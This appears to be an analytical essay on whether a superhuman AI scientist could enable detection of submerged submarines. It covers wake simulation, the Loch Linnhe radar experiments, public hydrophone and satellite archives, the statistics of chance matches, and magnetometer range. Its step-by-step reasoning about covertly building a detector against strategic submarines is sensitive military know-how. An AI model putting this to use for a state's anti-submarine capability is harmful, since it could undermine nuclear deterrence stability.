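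Engineers therefore use models that need less computation. Large-eddy simulation computes the big eddies and uses a formula for the effect of the small ones. Reynolds-averaged models need even less, because they compute only the average flow and treat all the turbulence as extra viscosity. One common version sets this extra viscosity at 0.09 × K² / ε, where K is the energy of the turbulence per kilogram of water and ε is the rate at which that energy turns into heat. The 0.09 comes from measurements of simple flows, such as the flow along a flat wall.

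Layering in the water damps vertical motion, so a turbulence model whose constant works for flow along a wall may fail in a submarine's wake. Researchers can correct the constant with experiments in tanks of layered water. A superhuman scientist might avoid the tank by computing every eddy of a much smaller wake and fitting the simpler model to the result. It would then have to extrapolate to a real wake, and would want at least one full-scale measurement to check the extrapolation.

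### Loch Linnhe

The 1987 experiment shows what such a measurement involves. The teams wanted to test models of how a ship generates internal waves and how radar images them. Britain's Royal Aerospace Establishment chose the loch because in summer it has a layer of fresh water a few metres deep, and because the sea-going tug *Roysterer* could reach it. On ten days between 2 and 22 September, the tug ran up and down past an instrument site, where a large buoy carried current meters, salinity and temperature sensors, and wind and wave instruments. Sensors on three pontoons and a research vessel took more profiles, and a second vessel carried a scanning laser that measured ripple slopes. A Canadian aircraft carried the radar, and a helicopter photographed the wake.

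The shape of the wake matched theory well. The waves form a V behind the ship, and half the angle of the V, φ, satisfies sin φ = c / U, where c is the wave speed and U is the ship's speed. When the tug moved at one metre per second, the radar image showed a half-angle of about 27 degrees, which implies a wave speed of 0.45 metres per second. Instruments in the water measured 0.42. Gasparovic and colleagues also calculated the brightness of the stripes along 180 metres of the pattern and found acceptable agreement with the image. But they write that the heights of the internal waves "have yet to be explained".

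For submarine detection, this gap matters more than the successes. The brightness calculation started from currents derived from instruments in the loch, so it tested only the steps from current to image. A simulation that started from the tug's hull might well have got the wave height wrong and carried that error through every later step. Graber (1996) similarly reports that in earlier experiments, models could explain the main features of the radar images once researchers supplied measurements from the water. For a 1984 experiment off Long Island, Gasparovic listed four moorings with 11 current meters, a chain of thermometers, echo sounders, and separate measurements of the wind and the ripples. A state searching for submarines would lack most of these measurements if it tried to predict the image from the hull alone.

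The teams returned to the loch in 1989 with a NASA DC-8 that carried radars operating at several wavelengths. Brown (1989) assembled the first images from the flights for NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in *Quick-Look Radar Images From the Loch Linnhe 1989 Experiment*. *Loch Linnhe '94* describes another round in 1994, with a radar on the hillside.

Later papers confirmed the shape of the wake but kept finding problems with the height of its waves. *Measurements of the internal wave wake of a ship* (Watson, Chapman and Apel, 1992) compared three ships in the loch. Waves from ships of 1,400 and 5,300 tonnes had similar heights, while those from a 29,000-tonne ship were two to three times as high. Changes in the layering were large enough to hide any effect of a ship's speed on wave height. The variation in height with depth also did not quite fit the theory.

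*Observations of ship-generated internal waves in SAR images from Loch Linnhe, Scotland* (Hogan, Chapman and colleagues, 1996) compared radar images at four wavelengths. At the longest, about six centimetres, the brightest parts of the striped pattern were only 0.7 decibels, or about 17 per cent, brighter than the darkest. At the shortest, they were 3.3 decibels brighter, slightly more than a factor of two. The models, which started from measured currents, put the stripes in the right places relative to those currents but made them too faint at the shorter wavelengths. *Backscatter modelling of ship-generated internal wave wakes* (Stapleton, 1994) also started from measured currents. Its brightness predictions generally agreed with the images, but it underestimated how far the stripes shift from one radar wavelength to another.

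Two of the surprises turned out to follow from known physics. *Multifrequency SAR Images of Ship-Generated Internal Waves* (Ouchi, 1997) explains why the wake appeared in a different position at a radar wavelength of 68 centimetres than at 24 or 6. Each radar wavelength responds to surface waves of a different length, and the wake's current disturbs waves of different lengths in different places.

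The other surprise was that a radar that measures motion implied surface currents of 50 to 100 centimetres per second, while instruments in the water measured 5 to 10. *Synthetic aperture radar interferometry applied to ship-generated internal waves* (Thompson and Jensen, 1993) traced the difference to wind blowing across the internal waves. In such wind, the current changes ripples moving toward the radar by a different amount than ripples moving away from it, and this imbalance looks like fast-moving water in the radar data.

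A superhuman scientist could probably have predicted both of these effects before anyone flew, since the explanations use equations that researchers already had. It is less clear that one could have predicted the wave heights or the faint stripes, where the error could come from wrong inputs or missing physics. In both cases, the researchers found the error by comparing their calculations with measurements.

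All the wakes in these comparisons came from surface vessels, in water with a very sharp density change close to the surface. A deep submarine usually moves at a higher Froude number and at a different distance from the density change, so the wave heights from the loch do not apply to it. The steps from current to image transfer much better, because ripples respond to a current in the same way whatever caused it. The searching state could therefore rely on these published experiments for about half of the chain with some confidence, but would have to find the wave height itself.

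### Everything that is not a submarine

A detector also has to reject look-alikes. The searching state can model one hull in as much detail as it likes, but the background includes everything else that roughens or smooths the sea. Tides flowing over an uneven seabed create natural internal waves. According to *Internal Waves at the UK Continental Shelf*, their amplitude can exceed 50 metres, whereas the tug's waves reached about half a metre. *Modulation-resonance mechanism for surface waves in a two-layer fluid system* (2019) describes the usual surface pattern of natural internal waves as wide smooth slicks between narrow rough bands, and notes that researchers still don't completely understand how it arises.

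A simulation may be able to handle common look-alikes. *Study of ERS tandem SAR imagery of the malin-hebrides shelf*, by Stapleton, Scott and colleagues, surveyed 39 strips of satellite radar images from west of Scotland and found that the tide deterministically generates internal waves at the edge of the continental shelf. A simulation can therefore use the tide to predict when many of these waves will appear. Rare look-alikes are much harder, because the simulation has to include the right events and make them occur as often as they do in the ocean.

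Suppose a detector is allowed only one false alarm per 100,000 cells of ocean. Its designers test it on ten million simulated cells and count 50 false alarms, half the number allowed. But the simulation leaves out a pattern that appears in one real cell in 10,000 and always triggers the detector, perhaps two sets of internal waves crossing under a rain squall. The true false alarm rate is then about ten times the limit. Simulating another billion cells would not reveal the mistake, because none of them would contain the pattern.

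In principle, a superhuman scientist would not need to list the patterns. It could simulate the ocean and the atmosphere from their basic equations, and rare patterns would appear without anyone having thought of them. But this would take a great deal of computation. To show six-centimetre ripples, the grid needs a point about every centimetre, or 2.6 trillion points for the surface alone of one 100-square-mile cell. The simulation would also need realistic weather, currents and natural films at the edges of the cell, which would have to come from a larger model or from observations.

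Sonar researchers have a similar problem. Park and Williams simulate sonar images of objects on the sea floor in *Utility of modeling and simulation in data starved scenarios*, and single out realistic scattering of sound from the floor itself as challenging.

### From simulated images to real ones

Researchers usually check whether simulated data are good enough by training a detector on them and testing it on real data. Kamirul and colleagues trained a neural network on tens of thousands of simulated radar images to tell the wakes of cargo ships from those of tankers, then tested it on real images from the NovaSAR-1 satellite. With no real images in the training set, three methods scored about 51, 52 and 60 per cent, where guessing would score about 50. When the team added 30 per cent of the real images to the training set, accuracy rose to between 69 and 72 per cent.

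Even the higher scores may overstate how well the method works. The 960 real images were rotated, flipped and otherwise altered copies of wakes from only five ships, so versions of the same wake probably appeared in both training and testing. The researchers also matched many of the simulated images to the size and speed of those five ships, and to the wind at the time. The simulated wakes looked much like the real ones to the eye, except that the real images also showed a turbulent wake.

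Results for vehicles on land are far better. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), with funding from the French defence ministry, trained a network to recognise ten types of vehicle, nearly all military, from simulated radar images alone. On real images it scored 80.6 per cent when trained with one simulator, 86.4 per cent with another and 87.9 per cent with both, where guessing would score about 10. The two simulators used the same digital models of the vehicles, so the gap of nearly six points between them came from their different approximations of how radar waves bounce. The team took the digital models from the internet and did not adjust them to match the vehicles in the test, which is encouraging for a state that knows its target only roughly.

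*Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) reviews earlier attempts in which accuracy on real images ranged from 55 to almost 95 per cent. Camus and colleagues point out that one of the results near 95 per cent came from an unusually favourable test and fell to 66 per cent when they made the test slightly less favourable.

A detector can also score well by relying on the wrong part of the image. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) cites work on a widely used set of radar images, which Camus and colleagues also used for testing, in which a network given only the ground around the vehicles still did better than chance. A submarine detector trained on simulated sea could similarly learn a quirk in how the simulator adds a wake to the water. It would then score well on simulated images and fail on real ones.

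Recent work on underwater sound is often not tested on recordings made at sea. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Evidence*, report that they recognised four vessels accurately, but only in simulated recordings. Sun, An and colleagues (2026), in *UA-Bench*, built a test from 375,051 simulated recordings of sonar pulses, communication signals and ship noise. Nine general-purpose audio models scored between 2 and 13 per cent on it, where guessing would score about 8. The models had no special training, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a purpose-built detector could do. Sun and colleagues also caution that their categories come from the simulation and do not correspond to real types of vessel.

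Basha and Nambiar (2026), in *Physics-informed simulation framework for realistic sonar image generation and statistical validation*, compared simulated sonar images with real ones without training a detector. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. It stayed below 0.07 for fine texture but reached 0.92 on one dataset for the overall brightness of ship images. They class 0.92 as low agreement and attribute it mainly to long hulls with complicated shadows. Their simulator imitates the look of a sonar image but does not compute how sound travels through the water, so a simulator that did might do better.

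### How far simulation could go

Physicists know the equations for water, ripples and radio waves, so a superhuman scientist wouldn't have to rely on simulation alone or compute every eddy. It could use the fastest adequate model for each step between the submarine and the sensor. It could also train a surrogate, a neural network that imitates a slow simulation with a tiny fraction of the computation. A few thousand runs of the slow simulation might be enough to train the surrogate, which could then cover millions of combinations of hull, depth, speed and weather.

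Weather forecasting shows how good learned models can be. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90 per cent of its test measures and ran in under a minute. But it was trained on 39 years of global weather records. No public archive of submarine wakes is comparable, and a model trained only on simulated wakes will reproduce the simulation's errors.

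Robotics gives stronger support. According to *Physical AI* (2026), engineers now routinely train walking robots entirely in simulation and put them to work without further training. They vary the simulated conditions at random so that real conditions fall within the range the robot has practised on. Where contact, soft materials or vision matter more, they typically need some real data as well. A wake in the open ocean seems closer to these harder cases, because engineers can't measure it on a bench as they can a robot's motors. Similar methods have worked to some extent under water. *Geometry-Time Graph Attention for 3-D TOA Localization in Underwater Acoustic Sensor Networks* (2026) mentions researchers who adapted models trained on simulated sound to deep-sea experiments in measuring range.

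A few real measurements can go a long way if the simulation is wrong in a simple manner. Suppose that

real wave height = a × simulated wave height + b

with the same a and b in all conditions. The navy could then fix both numbers with two runs of its own submarine and check them with a third. If a and b change with the hull, the depth or the layering, it would need runs across the whole range. The results from Loch Linnhe suggest some caution here, since the layering there changed the wave heights from run to run and the theory did not fully account for them.

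Simulation can reduce the amount of real data that a detector needs. Raeker (2023) found that simulated radar images cut the need for measured images by more than half without loss of accuracy. Camus and colleagues think real measurements are more useful for adjusting a simulator and validating the detector than for training it. A state that followed this advice would save its few runs with real submarines for those two purposes.

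The scientist could also combine a simulated submarine with measurements of a real sea. Heslinga (2024) studied how to add a small set of simulated objects to a large set of sonar data. In *Understanding model fidelity for training synthetic aperture sonar image classifiers*, Blanford and Williams used a tightly controlled sonar in air, calibrated precisely enough that they could place a simulated or measured target on a simulated or measured background.

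To simulate the wake, the searching state would compute how much each stripe brightens or darkens the sea and apply that change to real satellite images. This is probably a fair approximation when the stripes are faint and the natural currents are weak. The real images would include many of the look-alikes that nobody knows how to simulate, though the state would need some assurance that they did not already contain a submarine's wake.

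## What existing data could reveal

The searching state could get some of its data on the real sea from existing recordings. Satellites, hydrophones (underwater microphones) and sea-floor instruments have recorded the ocean for decades, and many of their operators publish the results. Some of these recordings probably contain signs of submarines that nobody has noticed. An AI could search them inside a data centre, out of the target state's sight. But hardly any of the recordings are labelled with the positions of submarines, so the AI would have little ground truth for checking its findings.

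### Satellites

The European Union publishes images from its Sentinel-1 radar satellites free of charge. Over the open ocean, these satellites mostly image squares about 20 kilometres on a side, one about every 100 kilometres along their track. The images show details down to about five metres, so they could show the stripes of an internal-wave wake if the stripes are strong enough.

Suppose an archive holds ten million of these squares, and 30 submerged submarines are scattered at random across the world's 360 million square kilometres of ocean. Each square covers 400 square kilometres, so about 330 of the images would show the sea above a submarine. Outsiders could not tell which ones, but a navy that owned ten of the boats could use their logs to label about 110 of the images, years after the satellite took them. No other state would notice, because the patrols were routine and the images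 are public. This would give the navy some verified data with little extra work, but it could not choose the weather or the depth, and it would learn about its own boats rather than the target state's.

Sea-height measurements look less promising. SWOT, a satellite that NASA and the French space agency launched in 2022, maps sea height by radar and revisits each place about every three weeks. Its data are public, on a two-kilometre grid and a noisier 250-metre one. A submarine's pressure raises and lowers the water just above it, over an area about as long as the hull. A bump ten centimetres high and 100 metres square would raise the average height of a two-kilometre cell by only a quarter of a millimetre. It would raise the average of a 250-metre cell by 1.6 centimetres, which the instrument's noise would probably hide. The maps do show large natural internal waves, so they could help a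 scientist learn what the background looks like.

### Sound and sea-floor instruments

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) listens for nuclear explosions at six hydrophone stations. According to CTBTO's *Hydroacoustic Supplier Event 2026* (2026), the hydrophones hang in groups of three, two kilometres apart, near the depth at which sound travels farthest. They record frequencies from 1 to 100 hertz. *The CTBTO Hydroacoustic Network at 25 years* gives the sampling rate as 250 samples a second. Analysts compare the arrival times at the three hydrophones to work out the direction a sound came from.

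A state looking for a new way to detect submarines could easily get recordings from the six hydrophone stations that monitor the oceans for nuclear tests. *The Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT International Monitoring System* (2022) explains that member governments receive the data through their national authorities, and that since 2014 anyone has been able to download data from the four stations on Australian, British and American territory. Outside researchers need a contract to get data from the other two. According to CTBTO's *vDec* page, each contract allows at most three people to request data and forbids them to pass it on. None of the recordings comes with submarine positions. The six stations, together with five seismic stations on land, can cover the world's oceans because the low-frequency sound of a nuclear explosion travels thousands of kilometres through water. The hydrophones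 would hardly register a quiet missile submarine unless it passed nearby.

Scientific observatories on the sea floor record far more detail over a much smaller area. The US National Science Foundation's Ocean Observatories Initiative (OOI) has more than 900 instruments in five arrays, which measure over 200 properties of the sea and the sea floor. The *OOI fact sheet* (2026) describes the data as free and available online in near real time. OOI reports that its cabled array off Oregon has five hydrophones that take 200 samples a second and six that take 64,000. IQOE's *Acoustic Capabilities of Existing Observing Systems* lists a Norwegian observatory that records frequencies up to 256 kilohertz.

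These archives depend on continued funding. *U.S. Begins Dismantling Major Ocean Observation Network* (Schuler, 2026) reported that the NSF had begun removing four of the five American arrays but would keep the old data online. Later in June 2026, the NSF's *Update on Ocean Observatories Initiative* announced a halt to further removals, but one array was already out of the water.

Fibre-optic cables may eventually extend acoustic monitoring to much more of the sea floor. In distributed acoustic sensing, an instrument on shore sends laser pulses down a cable and measures the light that tiny flaws in the glass scatter back. Sound stretches the fibre slightly and changes the returning light, so every few metres of cable can act as a separate sensor. The light fades after roughly 100 kilometres, which limits the method mostly to coastal waters. Cable owners control access to the recordings, and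 long archives are rare because a single cable can produce terabytes of data a day. The CTBTO wants to assess the method in pilot projects.

Navies own the archives with the best ground truth. *The Navy Is Tracking Some Strange Sounds Coming from the Ocean* (Braga, 2014) reports that the US Navy began laying hydrophones off the US Pacific coast in 1951, as part of a network called SOSUS. After the Cold War it let scientists use the network, but only inside a secure facility, because the data remain secret. A navy can match such recordings with the logs of its own boats, and presumably with the tracks of foreign submarines it followed at the time. Outsiders don't know how many such tracks exist.

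### What the navies take out

Navies also control part of what civilian observatories publish. NEPTUNE, a Canadian observatory off Vancouver Island, has hydrophones that can pick up submarines passing through the Juan de Fuca Strait. Braga says the Canadian military, sometimes at American request, diverted the hydrophone data to a military computer in a padlocked cage. It did this a few times a month, without warning, for hours or days at a time. The military took only the frequencies that ships and submarines produce, so scientists could still detect earthquakes.

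Naval staff then reviewed the recordings by hand, because the US Navy thought an algorithm for the job would be very difficult to write. The Navy said it kept less than 5 per cent, and the scientists got the rest back within days. The military also diverted data when it had nothing to hide, so that nobody could infer from a gap in the data that an exercise was taking place. According to PRI (2013), the US Navy hoped to reach similar agreements with observatories elsewhere, but Christopher Clark, an ocean acoustics expert at Cornell University, thought scientists outside the United States and Canada were unlikely to comply.

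The American cabled array has a similar arrangement. Until June 2023, its public archive left out broadband recordings sent to the Navy for review. Since then, it has released such recordings late, in separate folders named "addendum", according to the Ocean Observatories Initiative's *Update on RCA Broadband Hydrophone Data Availability, File Formats, and Directory Structure*.

This screening protects submarines only against effects the navies already know about. They check hydrophones and seismometers because they know a passing boat can disturb both. If a superhuman scientist thought of an effect on the water's chemistry or electrical properties, the relevant readings might still be in the public archive, because no navy would have had a reason to remove them. The folder names might also give the scientist a rough idea of when naval vessels were nearby, unless the Navy also diverts this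 array's data at random. But each instrument measures only a small patch of sea, so a submarine would have had to pass close to it.

### The loss of the *San Juan*

Analysts can learn a great deal from an old recording if they have enough ground truth. On 15 November 2017 the Argentine submarine ARA *San Juan* disappeared in the South Atlantic on its way home from Ushuaia to Mar del Plata. *CTBTO's Data and Analysis Pertaining to the Search*, by Nielsen, Zampolli and colleagues, describes how CTBTO staff searched their hydrophone data. The automatic system had flagged nothing because its designers had tuned it to find nuclear explosions and reject most other sounds. Five days after the disappearance, analysts began a special search, in which they kept only sounds whose direction fitted the planned route and compared the times with the boat's last contact.

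They found a short, sharp sound that came from near the boat's last known position, about three hours after its last message. It had reached hydrophones at Ascension Island, about 6,000 kilometres away, and at the Crozet Islands, about 7,700 kilometres away. CTBTO (2017) said at the time that its staff had sorted through many thousands of possible signals, and did not claim to be certain that the sound came from the submarine.

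As a calibration, the Argentine Navy then dropped a depth charge from an aircraft at a known position on 1 December, and the same two stations recorded the explosion. The analysts' estimate of its location from those recordings was 39 kilometres from the announced position. A year after the submarine disappeared, searchers found the wreck less than 20 kilometres from where the analysts had located the earlier sound.

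The case is encouraging for finding submarines in old data, because the recordings contained a useful signal that the software had rejected. But the analysts knew the date and the route, and the sound was loud enough to cross an ocean. A missile submarine on patrol tries not to make such a sound, and its route is secret.

The analysts' error estimate was also too optimistic. When they added data from a seismic station on land, the area that should have contained the source with 90 per cent probability shrank from about 33,700 square kilometres to 750, but the distance from their best estimate of the location to the wreck fell only from 19.8 to 19.0 kilometres. By the published dimensions, the wreck lay slightly outside the smaller area. Nielsen and colleagues also could not say what had made the sound. It contained an echo like that of an underwater explosion, but the delay of the echo differed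 slightly between the two stations, whereas the delay for the depth charge was the same at both.

### NIDAR

The US Navy had poorer ground truth for radar echoes it collected in the 1950s. Sailors had reported "spooks" on their radar screens near submerged submarines since the Second World War. Destroyer Development Group Two, a unit of the Atlantic Fleet, investigated these echoes from March 1956 to February 1959. The project was called NIDAR, for Nuclear Induction Detection and Ranging, after a theory about the spin of atomic nuclei in the air. By late 1958 even the inventor of the name had abandoned the theory, but crews continued to report echoes.

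Skolnik (1975) reviewed these reports at the Naval Research Laboratory in *A Review of NIDAR*. Crews said they had detected every type of American submarine, at depths down to 700 feet and ranges up to 32,000 yards, in calm and rough seas. The target looked like a cloud more than 500 yards wide and seemed to be in the air. At ranges of 4,000 to 6,000 yards, the echo was strongest when the crew tilted the antenna up 6 to 8 degrees. At 5,000 yards, a beam tilted up 7 degrees is about 1,800 feet above the sea.

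The run that Skolnik describes most fully took place on 15 January 1959. The destroyer USS *Glennon* used its gunfire-control radar to track the submarine USS *Crevalle*, which was moving at two knots with its keel 150 feet down. They set out on the same course, about 9,600 yards apart. For an hour and a half, the radar operators could usually make out "some sort of return" in the submarine's general direction and at about the right range. They kept track of it while the destroyer manoeuvred around another ship and after the submarine turned without warning. But several targets sometimes appeared at once, and the operator could not work out why.

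Skolnik summarises the crews' reports as "positive, but sporadic and not reliably reproducible on demand". In 1959 the Navy renamed the project and gave it to the Naval Research Laboratory, whose staff watched tests at sea. The staff concluded that the operators were locking onto sea clutter, the ordinary radar echo from waves. They then moved on to surface wakes and periscopes.

Skolnik thought his own laboratory had given up too early. Researchers had since learned that radar can detect convective cells, which are bubbles of rising air hundreds of metres across that last about 15 to 20 minutes. The cells matched the NIDAR echoes in size, height, drift and how irregularly they appeared. He therefore judged the effect to be real and suggested how a submarine might cause it.

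A moving hull raises the water slightly above its bow and stern and lowers it in between. Skolnik proposed that this moving bump stirs the humid air just above the sea. Humid air is lighter than dry air, so parcels of it would rise and form a cell that radar can detect. He admitted he could not explain the effect quantitatively and wrote that the model "might be completely incorrect".

A rough calculation counts against the mechanism, at least for the *Crevalle*. In Skolnik's charts, the bump is a foot high or less for a boat moving at 10 knots near the surface. Its height is roughly proportional to the square of the speed, so at two knots it would be about 25 times smaller, or around a centimetre at most. The *Crevalle*'s greater depth would reduce it further. The waves that day were much larger, and they and the 17-knot wind presumably stirred the air far more than the submarine did. A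 superhuman scientist could quickly do this calculation properly. But it would only rule out the mechanism, and Skolnik rightly warned against discarding observations because a theory about them had failed.

Rereading the reports could not settle whether the observations were real either. The more closely the echoes resembled those from natural convective cells, the more easily such cells could explain them without a submarine. Skolnik cites glider flights that found a new cell every 10 to 15 minutes over about two square kilometres of heated ground. If each cell lasts 15 to 20 minutes, there would be one or two above such a patch at any moment. Cells may be much rarer over the sea, but an operator who knew roughly where to look could still have found one by chance.

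To rule this out, somebody would have had to count the echoes when no submarine was there, and Skolnik describes no such comparison. He gives the wind and the sea state for the *Glennon*'s run but not the humidity, which his mechanism depends on. The best evidence for a real effect is that the echo seemed to follow the submarine through a turn the operators did not know about. More runs like that, including some with no submarine and the operators not told, could have settled the question, but no one could get those results from the old reports.

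### Matches by luck

An operator who can choose among several echoes will often find one in roughly the right place by chance. A superhuman scientist has the same problem on a far larger scale, because it can test millions of possible patterns against an archive.

The scientist might have 20 recordings, ten made with a submarine nearby and ten without, and test features, which are yes-or-no properties of a recording, such as whether the ripples are unusually bright at a certain spacing. If a feature has nothing to do with submarines, its value in each recording is like a coin toss. The chance that it correctly matches whether a submarine was nearby in all 20 recordings is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. A scientist who tests a million such features should therefore expect about one perfect match by luck, and has a 61 per cent chance of at least one. The scientist could not tell such a match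 from a real discovery using the 20 recordings alone.

With 40 recordings, the chance for each feature falls to 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. A million features would then have only about one chance in a million of producing a perfect fit. More generally, testing M features on n recordings produces M × 2⁻ⁿ lucky fits on average. To keep this number below some small value δ, the scientist needs

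n ≥ log₂(M / δ)

For δ = 0.01, a search through a million features needs 27 labelled recordings, and a search through a trillion needs 47. The number of recordings needed grows slowly with the number of features searched. This favours the proponents, since a state might well be able to label a few dozen recordings.

But the formula assumes that the true effect appears whenever a submarine is present and never otherwise. The infrared wakes that Moser's flights recorded in the 1950s and 1960s were much less regular. If the scientist accepts any feature that fits at least 16 of the 20 recordings, about 5,900 of the million random features will pass. At the same 80 per cent threshold, about 90 will pass with 40 recordings, and one or two with 60.

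Better theory can partly make up for missing labels. When fits are perfect, halving the list of features reduces the number of labelled recordings needed by one, so a theory that excludes 999 of 1,000 features reduces it by about ten. Internal wave theory can shorten the list because it predicts the angle of the V-shaped wake behind a boat from the boat's speed and the layering of the water. A scientist who looks only for a V with the right angle has very few features left to test. Skolnik's mechanism could not narrow the search this way because it did not predict how strong the echo should be or exactly when it should appear.

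### Making the most of a few labels

The scientist can also hold some data back. It could search for features in 20 recordings and test the best one on another 20 that it had not looked at. A feature that fit the first set by luck would have only one chance in a million of fitting the second set as well. But this protection weakens each time a feature fails and the scientist tests another, because the second set becomes part of the search. Thousands of AI copies with access to the same held-out recordings could very quickly make them useless as an independent test.

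Held-out data do not help if they have the same bias as the data used to find the signal. If a navy sends its submarine out only in good weather, every recording of it, old or new, will be from a calm sea. The scientist could mistake the effects of calm water for signs of the submarine, and would need recordings of calm seas without a submarine to discover the mistake.

Weak labels, which give only a rough idea of where a submarine was, are easier to collect. Satellite photographs can show that a missile submarine has left its berth. If it travels at five knots in an unknown direction, after a day it could be anywhere in a half-circle of sea with a radius of 120 nautical miles, or about 300 cells of 100 square miles each. After a week, the area grows to nearly 15,000 cells.

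Suppose a feature appears in every cell with a submarine but also in 1 per cent of empty ones. A day after a departure, it would appear in about three of the 300 cells by chance and in one because of the submarine. The number of chance appearances varies by about 1.7 either way, so a single departure provides little evidence. Over 27 departures, there would be about 81 chance appearances, give or take nine, and 27 caused by submarines, which would put the total three standard deviations above chance. With images taken a week after each departure, reaching the same confidence would require about 1,300 departures.

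Even a threshold of three standard deviations is too lenient for a large search, because about 1,350 of a million random features would pass it by luck. A threshold of five would bring the expected number of lucky passes below one, but would require about 75 departures with images from the first day. A fleet that sends out two boats a month would need about three years to provide them.

Images taken soon after a departure can also mislead a search, because submarines usually leave port on the surface, often with escorts, and dive only when the water is deep enough. A search that relied on the first hours might therefore find a way to detect the escort ships instead of submerged submarines. The searching state would do better to use weak labels to shorten its list of candidate effects, and to save its few exact positions for testing the candidates that remain.

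## Building and calibrating the instrument

Once a search of old data has narrowed the list to a few candidate effects, somebody has to build a sensor that can measure one of them from a distance. A steel hull's magnetic field is a convenient example because its formula is short and several teams have recently tested new magnetic sensors over the sea.

From far enough away, a hull acts like a bar magnet, and its field falls with the cube of the distance:

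B ≈ 10⁻⁷ × m / r³

B is the field in teslas, r is the distance in metres, and m is the hull's strength as a magnet in ampere-square-metres. Navies demagnetise their submarines and keep the real figures secret. If m is 100,000, for example, the field is about 10 nanotesla (nT, billionths of a tesla) at 100 metres and 10 picotesla (pT, trillionths) at one kilometre. The Earth's field is about five million times stronger than the hull's field at one kilometre.

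### Noise and averaging time

Even in a perfectly quiet place, a sensor's readings scatter. Engineers describe this intrinsic noise by its spectral density, ρ, which is the amount of noise in each one-hertz band of frequencies. The unit is picotesla per root hertz, because independent noises add as squares. If the noise is equally strong at all frequencies, a sensor that takes f readings a second will scatter by

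σ = ρ × √(f/2)

*A global phase fitting approach* (2021), which analyses a laboratory experiment on xenon atoms, gives a worked case. Two superconducting magnetometers, with one reading subtracted from the other, had a noise density of 7.2 femtotesla (thousandths of a picotesla) per root hertz. At about 915 readings a second, that gives a scatter of 154 femtotesla. Averaging for t seconds reduces the error to

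σ = ρ / √(2t)

A sensor with a noise density of 10 pT per root hertz has an error of about 7 pT after averaging for one second, 2.2 pT after ten seconds and 0.22 pT after 1,000 seconds. If neither the sensor nor the submarine moved, averaging for longer could make up for a noisier sensor.

An aircraft cannot wait that long, because the hull's signal stays near its peak only for about as long as the aircraft takes to fly r, its closest distance to the hull. At 100 metres per second and a closest distance of one kilometre, the aircraft has ten seconds, and the 10 pT signal is about 4.5 times the error. A drone at 25 metres per second has 40 seconds, which raises the signal to about 9 times the error, but it takes four times as long to search the same water. The sensor also has to be steady over these intervals. *Sensitive optical atomic magnetometer based on nonlinear magneto-optical rotation*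 (2010) states that at typical air speeds the sensor must be sensitive from 0.01 to 10 hertz, which covers changes that take between a tenth of a second and 100 seconds.

If we combine the two formulas, the range at which the signal stands out by a given ratio is proportional to

1 / (ρ^(2/5) × v^(1/5))

where v is the aircraft's speed. A sensor that is ten times quieter therefore reaches only 2.5 times as far. A superhuman scientist who made the sensor a thousand times quieter would extend its range about 16-fold, from one kilometre to 16, if nothing else disturbed it.

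Sensors that quiet already exist. Yue, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Research Progress of Superconducting Geophysical Vector Magnetic Survey Technology*, put the noise of superconducting magnetometers as low as 10 femtotesla per root hertz, a thousandth of that of the sensor in this example. The main limit on range is everything else that changes the sensor's reading.

### The aircraft and the sea

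The aircraft's motors, wiring and steel parts produce their own magnetic fields. Its movements also cause heading error, a change in the reading that occurs when the sensor turns, even if the field stays the same. *Suppression of heading error induced by vector light shift* describes heading error as a strong limit on one common type of atomic magnetometer when it moves, and attributes much of the error to the sensor's own laser light, which shifts the atoms' energy levels.

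Engineers correct such errors by calibration. In the laboratory, they can put the sensor in a known field. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Step Nonlinear Calibration of LTS SQUID-based Full Tensor Magnetic Gradient System*, did this with a Helmholtz coil, a set of wire loops whose field can be calculated from the current. In the air, the pilot rolls, pitches and turns the aircraft in a known pattern, and software estimates how each movement changes the reading and subtracts the effect. Engineers have used the same linear model for this since 1950.

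AI already helps with this work. In *Deep residual network-based magnetic compensation for a towed, CPT-based magnetometer detection system*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the linear model with a neural network, which left 14.5 per cent less interference than the best earlier method they tested. Because the hull's field falls with the cube of the distance, this would extend the detection range by only about 5 per cent.

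Engineers can also subtract one sensor's reading from that of another nearby, which removes disturbances that affect both equally but also most of a distant submarine's signal. With sensors one metre apart and a submarine one kilometre away, only 0.3 per cent of the signal remains.

Salt water moving through the Earth's magnetic field also adds noise. By a rough calculation, swell with an amplitude of one metre and a wavelength of 200 metres produces about 1 nT just above the surface and 50 pT at a height of 100 metres, which is still five times the signal from the assumed hull at one kilometre. Flying higher would reduce this noise but take the aircraft farther from the submarine. Software can filter out some of the noise because waves have a characteristic rhythm, and a superhuman scientist could presumably filter it better than anyone has so far.

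People easily forget the gap between the laboratory and the field. In 2026, news reports claimed that a secret CIA magnetometer had found a downed American airman by detecting his heartbeat from far away. Chávez and Yao (2026) reply in *Quantum's Quietest Branch* that the technique works centimetres from the body in a shielded room, not from a helicopter forty miles away. By the cube law, the field at forty miles would be about 10¹⁸ times weaker than at five centimetres. Chávez and Yao are otherwise enthusiastic about magnetometers, which they think can find submarines and are ready for military use.

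### Four sensors outside the laboratory

A drone-towed Chinese magnetometer is the best documented of the recent sensors. According to The Star's *China unveils drone-mounted quantum device for submarine detection in South China Sea* (2025), the drone surveyed an area of 400 by 300 metres off Weihai, carrying the sensor on a 20-metre cable to keep it away from the motors. The sensor has a design sensitivity of 8 pT. The primary paper, *Towable geomagnetic surveying system based on autonomous omnidirectional CPT atomic magnetometer* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), reports an overall in-flight accuracy of 2.517 nT, or 0.849 nT after correction for the sensor's heading, the drone and daily changes in the Earth's field.

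The corrected accuracy is about 100 times worse than the design figure. The assumed hull's field would be 8 pT at about 1,080 metres, but would reach 0.849 nT only within about 230 metres. This comparison is a little harsh, because map accuracy includes slow drifts that a search for a brief signal could filter out.

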